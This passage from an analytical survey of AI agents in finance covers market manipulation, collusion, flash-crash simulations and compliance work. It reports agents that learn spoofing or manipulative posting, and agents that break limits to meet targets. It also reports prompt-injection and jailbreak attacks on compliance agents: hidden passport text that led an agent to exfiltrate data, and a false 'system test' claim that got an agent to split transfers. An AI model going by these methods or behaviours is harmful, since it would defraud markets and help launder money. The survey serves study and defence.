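*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to model what encourages traders to spoof. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), Byrd put a hand-written spoofing program into a simulated stock market and trained a second program to recognise its pattern of orders. He then replaced the spoofer with a reinforcement-learning agent that simply maximised profit, and the agent found by itself that spoofing was the best strategy.

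Byrd then used the recogniser to change the rewards the agent received during training. The agent stopped spoofing and remained profitable, although spoofing would have earned more. The result is encouraging for known kinds of manipulation, but a recogniser trained on spoofing may miss a strategy that no one has described.

*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes another simulation, in which a reinforcement-learning trader controlled an LLM that wrote social media posts read by other traders. The trader learned to adjust the posts' tone to move the market in its favour, which raised its profit by about 50%, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. Some of the false posts that mislead trading agents could therefore come from another firm's agent, even though its owner never asked for them.

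In both of Byrd's experiments, the trader that learned to manipulate used reinforcement learning. An LLM trading agent would not need to discover spoofing, because its training text probably describes it. Whether it would spoof depends more on its targets and instructions, as in the staged tests of insider trading.

### Would it happen in a real market?

There are good reasons to doubt that the simulated collusion would appear on an exchange. Dou and colleagues' baseline had only two speculators, and collusion generally weakened as they increased the number to nine. Their programs also needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. At one trade per second during US stock market hours, that would take from just over three years to about 8,500 years. The simulated market kept the same rules and kinds of participants throughout, whereas in a real market firms enter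 and leave, regulations change, and a crisis can make old experience useless.

A rival could also exploit a program that holds back. In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues reply that no speculator would want to introduce a better algorithm, because the others would copy it and everyone's profits would fall. This argument is not very convincing, since a firm could make a lot of money before its rivals copied the algorithm.

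Their answer to the problem of training time is better. Trading firms often train such programs in simulated markets before using them with real money, and a simulation can run millions of periods quickly. Reinforcement learning is also in commercial use already, for example in an order type that the SEC approved for Nasdaq. But a program trained in simulation would also have to cope with rivals that were not in its training. Tran and Yu's experiments, in which the training partner determined what the agent learned, show that it may not be able to.

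LLM agents don't need the long training, as Fish and colleagues point out. They can also work in unfamiliar settings, and many firms may use the same few models. Dou and colleagues had all their speculators use the same algorithm with the same settings. They say this similarity helps collusion but is not strictly necessary. Similar agents may also herd without coordinating, which is a separate risk.

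Field evidence is scarce. Former SEC chair Gary Gensler said that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, but his statement is not a published measurement. Outside finance, Fish and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. Collusion could explain this, but so could better knowledge of what customers will pay. For now, collusion by reinforcement-learning traders is a plausible risk in markets with a few dominant firms, and the evidence that LLM traders would collude is weaker.

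### The problem of proving intent

US competition law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, including in financial markets. Dou and colleagues write that enforcers look for communication or other evidence of shared intent. Two programs that separately learn to trade less aggressively leave no such evidence, even if their effect on prices is the same as a cartel's.

*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects to calling this collusion, because the word implies a secret agreement and wrongdoing. The objection is strong for the learning error, where neither program responds to the other. It is weaker for punishment, where each program holds back because of how the other would react. Economists call this tacit collusion when people do it, though US law generally permits it if there is no agreement.

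Manipulation raises a similar problem, because US commodities law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before it is filled. A Q-learning table contains estimated values, not plans, so a prosecutor would have to prove the intent of the people who built or ran the agent. They may have told it only to make a profit. The case against them would be stronger if they had seen thousands of suspicious cancellations and left the agent running. EU rules depend less on intent, because they also cover orders likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price.

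The written reasoning of LLM agents is unreliable evidence of intent. Several of Tran and Yu's pricing agents wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which the model whose reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. An investigator who searched only for openly collusive statements could miss such a case and suspect a harmless agent.

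One legal approach is to look at the supplier. In a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, competitors coordinate through a company that deals with all of them. The earlier version of Dou and colleagues' paper likens firms' use of similar AI models to this arrangement. But institutions have ordinary reasons to buy from the same few suppliers, so a shared model is weak evidence of a conspiracy unless the supplier or its customers knew what the model would do.

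Another approach is to hold firms responsible for understanding their own systems. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues). He was speaking about pricing technology, but the same principle could apply to trading. Giving an agent a lawful goal would then not be enough, and the firm would also need to test how the agent responds when a rival trades more aggressively.

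The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain kinds of pricing algorithm, which would avoid the need to prove an agreement. Tran and Yu's method could help enforce such a ban because it shows whether an agent punishes competition. But it requires a copy of the agent and a realistic copy of its market, and a regulator may have neither. Dou and colleagues warn that a simpler rule limiting an agent's memory might prevent punishment but strengthen the learning error, leaving prices just as inefficient.

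Regulators could also monitor the whole market. Kurshan and colleagues propose that regulators run their own agents to search anonymised data from many institutions for collusive or destabilising patterns. This would help because no single firm's records can reveal coordination with another firm. But trading data alone may not show whether agents are punishing each other or making the same mistake, so a regulator would still need to test the agents before deciding what to change.

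## Could many similar agents cause a market crash?

Agents that react alike can move a market without colluding. In simulations, a few hundred AI agents can crash the price of a thinly traded stock this way, sometimes without an attacker. It is much less certain that agents could crash a large market, because that depends on how many of the same shares they hold and who is ready to buy when they sell.

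### How similar decisions become a crash

People often herd (make the same trade at the same time) by copying one another. Agents could herd even without observing one another's trades if they run on the same few models and read the same news.

Suppose 1,000 agents each own 300 shares of a small company and read a report that it is under investigation. If their judgements differed, some would sell, others would hold, and a few might buy. But if they all run on the same model, most may sell within minutes. The first sales go to the buyers offering the most, so later ones go through at lower prices.

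The falling price then becomes a reason to sell. Agents that had kept their shares are now losing money, and other firms' software may react to the fall even if it hasn't read the report. Market makers may offer to buy fewer shares because they don't want to be left with a falling stock. Each sale then moves the price further than before.

The fall stops when enough buyers decide the shares are cheap. If the report was false, the price may recover within minutes, but an investor whose agent sold near the bottom still loses money.

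### The Flash Crash of 2010

Conventional algorithms produced a similar spiral on 6 May 2010. Investors were already nervous about European debt when an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures) worth over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm's algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

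That rule treated trading volume as a sign of demand. High-frequency traders first bought many of the contracts, then began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The algorithm sold faster as volume rose, as CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010) explains, although few traders wanted to keep what it sold.

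Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related assets, spread the fall to shares by buying the cheap futures and selling shares. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion of market value. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterwards.

This account comes from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some people in the industry found it unconvincing. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, stressed that there was no single culprit and that buyers were already scarce before the big sale (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). The selling algorithm's exact role is therefore disputed. But the crash does show how quickly automated reactions can amplify one another,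 even if the programs do not share a model or strategy.

### Do AI agents trade alike?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's orders that the gap between the price and the asset's true value could explain, and compared what was left. If these leftovers were independent, they would mostly cancel out in a large group of traders. If they are correlated, some of their effect remains however large the group becomes:

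variance of the group's average = σ² × [(1 − ρ) / N + ρ].

Here σ² is the variance of one trader's leftover, N is the number of traders, and ρ is the average correlation between any two of them. As N grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but ρ does not. In the tests, the variance could not fall below 0.010, about half of a single model's 0.021.

The correlation was higher between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so buying from several suppliers may diversify a market less than regulators would hope. Wang and Saxena cite a similar result from a comparison of more than 350 LLMs. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

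The trading result is less certain than its statistics suggest. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and these are not independent because each model appears in six of them. The residuals also include reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions, some of which may be sensible, so a high correlation does not prove that the models make the same mistakes.

Agents that trade alike can even help a market. When Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with LLM agents in a simulated market, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. They then showed every agent eight comments per round claiming that its estimate of fair value was 25–30% too high. In a market with only LLM agents, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the error in a market with only random traders. But the comments also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so the test combined false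 information with something close to prompt injection.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in that test, traded in the wrong direction most often. This fits the claim in the paper's title, but three models are too few to establish it.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that LLM traders mostly kept prices near the asset's fundamental value in an experiment that tends to produce bubbles when people take part. But their final portfolios differed less in value than people's did, which suggests that their strategies were less varied.

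### Evidence that AI herds less than people

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. In its simplest version, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Hansen and Lee count a trader as herding if it ignores its own signal and follows the majority.

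The professionals followed their own signals in 46–51% of decisions and the AI agents in 61–97%, depending on the version of the experiment. People herded in about 5–6% of decisions. The agents, which ran on four models from 2024 and early 2025, never herded in the main tests.

That restraint was partly a mistake, because in one version the price adjusted too slowly to earlier trades, which sometimes made following the crowd profitable. In one example, the asset cost 62. A trader with a bad signal should still have valued it at 83 because several others had bought it, but the model used only its own signal and valued it at 30.

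An updated presentation of the study, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026), shows how much the result depends on the agents' instructions. When Hansen and Lee guided the agents towards the most profitable choices, the agents herded in 47% of decisions. They treat this guidance as a stand-in for the tuning a financial institution would probably do, so the agents firms use may herd more than the original result suggests.

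The experiment also gave each trader its own signal, so traders who relied on their signals often disagreed. But a thousand agents that rely on the same headline will trade alike. Hansen and Lee's finding is therefore good evidence against one cause of bubbles, the urge to follow a crowd, but it doesn't address shared models and news, which they leave to other research.

### What published trading agents lack

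Wang and Saxena's FARSIGHT study examined whether trading agents have safeguards that would interrupt such a spiral. It covered 15 academic designs that make their own trading decisions, selected from 127 candidate papers. Fourteen take news as an input, and the papers behind 12 of them used models from the GPT-4 family, so a false story or a weakness in one model family could affect most of the designs.

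None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the LLM. TradingAgents has a risk team that can overrule a trade, but the team consists of LLM agents that exchange messages and debate.

The researchers also checked the seven designs with published code. None uses anything outside the model to enforce a limit on losses or positions. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss, a price at which the position should be sold, is just a number the model writes in its report. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its released code contains neither.

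These are research prototypes, not banks' production systems. None of the seven releases contains code that sends orders to a broker, so the missing limits can cause losses only after someone connects the agent to an account, and the broker may have its own limits. A paper can also omit a safeguard that a working system has. The code audit relied largely on an LLM, whose three runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. A separate code search confirmed that no release could place orders.

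### Four hundred agents and one headline

To estimate the harm the missing safeguards could cause, Wang and Saxena simulated one hour of trading in a single stock with a true value of $100. Value traders, who know what the stock is worth, buy 80 shares per second for every dollar the price is below $100. Steady selling of 200 shares per second therefore lowers the price by about $2.50, at which point these traders buy all 200.

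Each agent holds 300 shares and decides what to do every four minutes, at a different moment from the others. Its decisions follow the probabilities the researchers measured in their single-agent tests of Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini. When an agent decides to sell, it sells all its shares in one order.

The researchers then published a fake report of an accounting investigation in the simulated market. They counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. When DeepSeek made the decisions, the market crashed in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. With 400 agents, it crashed in every run with all three models.

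The speed of the selling mattered more than the number of shares sold. The 400 agents together owned 120,000 shares, and when the researchers had a single seller sell that many over ten minutes, the price fell only 2.6%. The agents sold theirs in about four minutes, at roughly 470 shares per second. That rate alone would lower the price by about $6, but the average fall was nearly $10, probably because the agents sold in large blocks and each block moved the price further as the market became more volatile.

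A model that requests confirmation can prevent this kind of crash. The fake AP tweet had no effect on a market of Luna agents, which usually held their shares. The same tweet caused a crash in every run with 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents.

Some agents also made price falls worse when there was no attacker. In the most severe test, an outside seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes. The price fell 9.2% without agents and 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, which tended to sell when the price was falling and their position was losing money. It fell 10.8% with 400 Gemini agents, which bought some shares at the lower prices. Luna agents ignored price changes and made no difference to the fall. The 17.3% result therefore can't be generalized from DeepSeek to other LLMs.

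The table shows the average maximum fall in the price with 400 DeepSeek agents and different safeguards.

| Safeguard | Fake headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
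| Hard limits outside the model | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt outside the model | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause imitated Limit Up-Limit Down, a US rule for individual stocks. In the simulation, the price could not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stayed at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stopped for five minutes. The pause never started in 300 runs with the fake headline, because the agents' orders arrived over several minutes and the average fell along with the price.

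The automatic halt reacted sooner. Without calling the LLM, it froze agents' new orders for ten minutes when the price fell unusually far within a minute. The hard limits capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading after a 3% loss. With only these limits in place, the market still crashed in 6% of the headline runs, because many agents sold before they had lost anything.

The loss limit had to stop the agent without selling its shares. With a stop-loss that sold at the same 3% threshold, 400 of 450 shocks turned into price falls of more than half, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past the threshold. A rule that protects one account can therefore be dangerous when hundreds of accounts use it.

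The automatic halt also caused false alarms. In a calm hour, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A less sensitive threshold reduced these false alarms.

### How far this applies to real markets

The market still crashed after many changes to the simulation. Mixing the three models barely reduced the crash rate, and the headline still caused a crash in 92% of runs with 200 agents. Giving agents different investment styles, such as long-term saver or day trader, cut the crash rate with 200 agents to 4%, but with 400 agents the market still crashed every time. In a smaller check, Luna made live decisions at the simulated prices, and the market crashed about as often as before.

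Timing made the largest difference. When each agent made decisions at its own interval, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs. Real agents don't all work at the same pace, so the main result probably overstates the danger from 400 of them. With 600 agents, the market still crashed in 97% of runs with varied intervals.

The number of agents is also misleading, because the number of shares they sell matters more. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of Robinhood's agentic trading accounts. But each simulated agent owned $30,000 of the same stock, probably far more than most retail customers hold in one company. If each owned $1,000, selling as many shares would take 45,000 agents.

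Other assumptions could make the simulation too pessimistic, since nobody in it denies the false report and the agents cannot search for a second source. It could also be too optimistic, because its value traders always know the true price and keep buying, whereas buyers withdrew in the 2010 flash crash. The simulation suggests that a crash is plausible in a small stock popular with retail agents. It is much weaker evidence about large stocks, the market as a whole, or banks, which rarely let AI trade on its own.

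*Project Logos* (2026) will test LLM agents in a setting closer to institutional investing. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a simulated market in which the agents manage portfolios. They will compare LLM agents with rule-based ones and look for conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less alike. According to the BIS's project poster, they will also study stress and possible interventions. The project was still under way in June 2026, and its partners have not published results.

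### Should regulators be able to halt the whole market?

In the June 2026 speech that introduced the project to central bankers, Breeden asked whether markets need new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She presented this as a question for research. She also suggested studying whether firms could build public policy goals into their agents' objectives.

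She reasons that regulators can no longer ask only whether each firm uses its models well, but must also ask whether anyone can observe and contain what the models do together. A firm can stop its own agents but not its competitors', and each agent's sale may look reasonable by itself. The recovery after the five-second pause in 2010 suggests that even a brief halt can give buyers time to return.

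In an April letter to Parliament, the Bank of England said that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, but that the risks could grow rapidly (Breeden, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned again in November that autonomous AI could amplify volatility (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The same month, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised concerns about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data. He also warned that agents could speed up bank runs by moving deposits faster than banks can respond (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

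A halt aimed at faulty AI would be hard to operate, because someone would have to decide within minutes that AI was the cause. After the Flash Crash, regulators took almost five months, until 30 September 2010, to publish their findings (CFTC, *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS*). A halt triggered by prices alone avoids this problem. US stock markets already have one, which stops trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. But a crash in a single small stock would not trigger it, and the FARSIGHT results show that even a pause designed for individual stocks can miss a crash.

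Traders may also sell earlier if they expect a halt. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within days, after it stopped trading on two days and critics blamed it for encouraging investors to sell before trading stopped. A halt in one country could also shift selling to others. In 2010, the disruption spread between trading venues within minutes, so a halt would work better if regulators coordinated it across connected markets.

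Stopping only AI agents would leave other investors free to trade, but it could remove buyers as well as sellers. Gemini's agents, for instance, bought some of the shares that others were selling.

A halt could also trap investors when bad news is true. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the stock's true value by 8%. Without safeguards, the agents pushed the price 9.6–11.1% below the new value, and their owners did worse than investors who held on. With the automatic halt and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. This is a good argument for stopping agents that are all selling at once, but a weaker one for stopping everyone, because only the value traders, who were still free to trade, brought the price to the right level.

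## What can go wrong when agents do compliance work?

A compliance agent can be fooled by the customer it is checking, treat an innocent customer unfairly, or miss a real criminal, a mistake the bank may not discover for years. In published tests, language models sharply reduced false alarms but also missed some of the people and payments they should have flagged.

### What the work involves

Compliance staff try to stop customers and employees from using the institution to break the law. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who a customer is and, if the customer is a company, who owns it and where its money comes from. Sanctions screening software compares the names of customers and payees with official lists of people and organisations that the institution must not serve. Anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring looks for payments that may hide the proceeds of crime, and trade surveillance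 looks for insider dealing or manipulation in traders' orders and messages. When staff find something suspicious, they may have to report it to the authorities.

Agents and other AI systems can help with each of these jobs. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026) describes a KYC system that turns scanned pages into text, discards most of the irrelevant ones and uses a model to extract the details the bank needs. Human review is optional. In *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) built an agent that searches the web for bad news about a customer and calculates a risk score. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes agents that draft suspicious activity reports for an investigator to correct.

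### One alert from trigger to closure

Suppose a café normally takes in $15,000 a month. In one week, its owner makes eleven cash deposits of about $9,000 each and then sends $95,000 to a company abroad. US banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, so repeated deposits just below that amount are a well-known warning sign. An ordinary software rule raises an alert.

An agent then collects evidence. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes a design in which this includes the customer's transactions and KYC profile, the bank's policies and similar past cases. An agent that chooses its own searches is already deciding which evidence can affect the outcome.

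The bank may also ask the owner for an explanation. He replies that he sold a second café for cash, and he attaches an invoice for kitchen equipment from the company abroad. The agent decides whether to believe his explanation, then dismisses the alert, keeps monitoring the account, or escalates the alert to an investigator. If it can dismiss alerts without approval, a human may never look at the case.

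If the agent escalates an alert, an investigator opens a case and an agent may draft the report to the authorities. The drafting agent decides which facts to include, and the investigator may not notice what it left out. A person then decides whether to file the report and whether to keep the account open. The bank closes the alert and stores the record, which an agent may later read as a "similar past case".

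### The customer supplies the evidence

Compliance agents routinely read hostile text, because some of the people they check are criminals who fill in the forms, write the payment descriptions and send the invoices. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI security in finance, counts KYC and AML systems among the most exposed to prompt injection, because they read outside text and can act through tools. A bank cannot solve this by ignoring customers' documents, since it needs them as evidence.

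In TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, researchers attacked a demonstration system that processes passports. According to Biometric Update's *KYC in the age of LLMs*, the agent treated text hidden in a passport as an instruction. It queried a database and sent the results to an outside address, using only tools its owner had approved. TrendAI sells security products. Its demonstration shows that the attack is possible but does not show how often it would work at a bank.

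A forged invoice from the café owner can fool an agent without hidden instructions, just as fake headlines fooled trading agents. A criminal rejected by one bank can try another with a better forgery. If several banks use the same model, a document that fools one bank may fool the others.

### Attacks in simulated financial jobs

FinVault (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of such attacks. It tested agents based on ten models in 31 simulated jobs, such as approving loans and reviewing international transfers. Each simulation had a working database, so the researchers could check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. They defined 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory cases, such as approving a transfer despite a sanctions warning. They attacked each weakness in eight ways, including role play, false claims of authority and emotional pressure, for a total of 856 attacks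 per model.

On average, 6.7% of attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, the most resistant model, and 50.0% against Qwen3-Max, the least resistant. An attacker who could try all eight methods would do much better, since at least one method worked on 26% of the weaknesses with Haiku and 86% with Qwen3-Max.

In the category that Yang and colleagues call compliance and anti-money laundering, attack success rates ranged from 11.5% to 52.1%. Four of the ten models, including the two most resistant, did worst in this category. But these results are only weak evidence about anti-money laundering work, because the category includes tax planning and the design of trading strategies, while the analysis of suspicious transactions is in the credit category.

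In one case, an attacker got an agent that reviewed international transfers to split a large transfer into ten smaller ones by falsely claiming that the request was only a system test. Splitting a transfer this way helps a customer avoid reporting rules. Researchers report that this attack worked every time.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist attacks better. The attackers mostly made their requests directly to the agent, whereas a money launderer may only be able to send documents. FinVault doesn't cover trade surveillance, where the person under suspicion works for the firm and may know what the agent looks for.

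### Rewarding an agent for missing crime

A bank soon notices when an agent escalates an innocent customer, because an investigator reads the file and finds nothing. But if the agent dismisses a real criminal, the decision looks correct unless somebody else uncovers the crime.

Accuracy and the number of alerts cleared are misleading measures of success when few alerts involve real crime. Suppose 200 of 10,000 alerts do. An agent that dismisses every alert is right 98% of the time and clears the whole queue, but it misses all 200. Another agent catches 190 of them by escalating 1,000 alerts, but it is right only 91.8% of the time and leaves investigators with far more work.

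A better approach is to weigh the costs of the two errors. The agent should escalate whenever

chance of crime × cost of missing it > cost of a review.

If a review costs $50 and a missed case costs $100,000, the agent should escalate any alert with more than a 0.05% chance of being real, so it should escalate an alert about a customer who is 99.9% likely to be innocent. An agent asked whether the customer "looks suspicious" would probably dismiss that alert. The cost of a review should also include the harm to innocent customers whose payments the bank delays.

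A target can make the problem worse. If managers want an agent to dismiss 95% of alerts but 8% need investigation, the agent can only reach the target by dismissing some alerts that need it. In the portfolio experiment described earlier, most models broke a limit when that was the only way to meet their target. FinVault and the performance tests below did not set such targets, so the claim that compliance agents would do the same is an inference.

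An agent can also miss crime without misbehaving. A manager may choose whichever of two versions of an agent escalates fewer cases. A supplier may train a model on analysts' past decisions, in which every criminal they missed appears as an innocent customer.

### What models miss in tests

Sanctions screening is easier to test than AML monitoring, because the official lists name the people who should trigger an alert. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tests three models that a bank can run on its own computers. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, created 12,200 artificial customers. Of these, 1,200 represented people on the UK or EU lists, many with a different spelling or a small error in the date of birth. The others were not on the lists, but some had names similar to those of people who were.

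Matching software raised the alerts, and the models decided which ones to dismiss. A written policy allowed them to dismiss an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was somebody else. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that dismissed an alert only when the dates of birth conflicted. The table leaves out customers affected by an error in the data.

| Method | Listed people wrongly dismissed, out of 1,097 | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened |
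|---|---|---|
| Simple date rule | 0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 0.6 |

That error had reversed the conclusion about safety. Huyut had accidentally given 21 listed people dates of birth that conflicted with the lists, so the rule dismissed some of them and looked about as unsafe as the models. Without those 21 customers, the rule missed no one on the lists, and none of the models met the safety standard Huyut had set in advance.

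The models failed in different ways. DeepSeek usually treated small date errors as proof of a different person, although the policy prohibited this. Gemma mostly mistook variants of a name for different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen dismissed the alert even though its own assessment supported escalating it. A supervisor who read only Qwen's reasons would have found nothing wrong with them.

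The matching software missed more listed people than any of the models did. It raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200, so those cases never reached the models. A bank that tests only its new agent could overlook these misses.

Two other tests are more favourable to language models. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) compared them with matching software at the US Federal Reserve Board. The larger models produced 92% fewer false alarms than the best software and detected 11% more true matches. But the test used only addresses and names of organisations from ten Western countries. It left out personal names, partly because they can be written in many ways in another alphabet. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) used 756,000 pairs of records that analysts had labelled. Language models scored 98–99%, compared with 91.3% for a set of rules. Names written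 in different scripts were a typical source of the models' errors.

Tracing money is harder than matching names, because the agent has to decide where to look. In *AMLBench*, Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-6 Astra a few known transfers from each of 24 real cryptocurrency cases and asked it to find the rest. On average, 81% of the transfers it reported belonged to the case, but it found only 60% of those it should have.

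In the three largest cases, the agent found less than 2% of the transfers. For the crypto exchange Bybit, it reported 2,085 transfers, and 94% of them were correct, but the full list had 199,518. An investigator who checked the agent's report line by line would find few errors and could wrongly conclude that the work was nearly complete. The agent had only 50 rounds of searching per case, so a longer investigation might have found more.

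*Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) found that the best of 14 models had a pass rate of 43% in complete AML investigations. Longer tasks also give models more chances to fail. Ding and colleagues found that scores on their Chinese finance benchmark fell by 15.4 points when models had to complete a whole chain of steps.

An agent can give valid citations and still make a poor decision. In tests on artificial anti-money-laundering data, 98% of the citations from Torres and colleagues' system were valid. But its choice of alerts to escalate scored only 0.62 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases.

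### Unfair decisions

A bank can tell its agent to ignore religion and ethnicity, but other details may reveal them. A name can suggest a family's origin, and regular payments to one country can suggest where a customer was born. If past alerts often involved such payments, the agent may treat them as suspicious even when the customer is a nurse sending money to her parents. The EFR describes the same problem in insurance, where a pricing agent finds patterns that act as proxies for protected groups.

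Name-matching software can miss listed people and stop innocent ones. In Huyut's test, the software found every listed person whose name matched exactly, but only 69% of those with a Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name. A bank could catch more of them by accepting looser matches, but it would also stop more innocent people with similar names, most of them from the same communities.

An agent that relies on the results of past checks can make bias in those checks permanent. Suppose two groups of 10,000 customers each include 100 criminals. The bank checks 2,000 customers in the first group and finds 20 criminals. It checks 1,000 in the second and finds 10. An agent that looks only at the number of criminals found will conclude that the first group is twice as risky and keep checking it twice as often. Next year's totals will appear to confirm this. The bank could avoid the mistake by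 comparing the percentage of checks that find a criminal, which is 1% in both groups.

Past rejections are even worse evidence, because a rejection does not prove that the applicant did anything wrong, and the bank rarely learns how that applicant would have behaved as a customer. If an agent uses old rejections as a guide, each new rejection becomes another example for the next decision. The EFR warns that an agent's decisions can narrow in this way even when people formally oversee it. Its example is an insurance agent that reuses its reasons from old settlements and becomes less sensitive to new evidence.

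### Closed accounts and secret investigations

A customer who loses an account may be unable to pay rent or receive wages. They need to know what to correct, and can't learn that from a message like "Our system identified a risk." A more detailed explanation from an agent may be unreliable, as Qwen's contradictory answers show. From July 2027, an EU regulation will require meaningful human intervention when banks use AI to refuse or end a customer relationship. Customers will also be able to ask for an explanation and challenge the decision.

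A bank must often keep an investigation secret so that the suspect cannot move the money or destroy evidence. If a customer-service agent can read compliance notes, it could reveal the investigation when a customer asks why a payment is late. Even without access to the notes, it could reveal it by asking a customer about a particular payment. An agent that searches the web for news about a customer also reveals the customer's name to the search company.

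The bank can usually explain some problems, such as an expired document or a failure to verify the owner's income, without mentioning an investigation. It therefore needs separate records of what staff may tell the customer and what they must keep confidential. If an agent writes one summary for both purposes, the summary is likely to reveal confidential information or tell the customer too little.

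### Would people do better?

Agents could reduce the time analysts waste on compliance alerts. Almost all sanctions alerts are false, and AML monitoring also produces many alerts that lead to no action. A real case may wait in the queue while analysts review these files. Analysts can also interpret the same policy differently, and they may be less careful at the end of a long day. An agent doesn't get tired and can read a foreign-language invoice without waiting for a translator.

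Financial institutions and their suppliers report that agents save a lot of time on compliance work. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says that agents halve the time needed to research alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). Castellum.AI, which sells compliance software, claims that its agents cut review time by 83%, and its platform reportedly resolves up to 95% of alerts (Cross, 2026, *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%*). The FSB writes that financial institutions have reported faster and more accurate KYC checks. All these claims come from companies that sell or use the systems. Time savings also don't measure how much crime the agents missed, because an agent that wrongly dismisses alerts saves time too.

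A model may make the same mistake every time, whereas a careless analyst misses a few cases at random, so a criminal who discovers the model's mistake can exploit it repeatedly. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes one response, which the organisation is exploring for merging entries from different watchlists. One model decides whether two entries describe the same person, and another looks for reasons that decision might be wrong. People review the pair if the models disagree, so this check doesn't catch mistakes that both models make.

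A fair comparison would give analysts and agents the same alerts, including known crimes and forged documents that neither could recognise as part of a test. It would count missed crimes and false alarms separately, compare results across customer groups, and include cases that the matching software failed to flag. Huyut, Allen and Hatfield compared models with software, and FinVault and AMLBench had no human participants. Without results from human analysts, it is hard to know whether a 43% pass rate is worse than what a bank's analysts achieve today.

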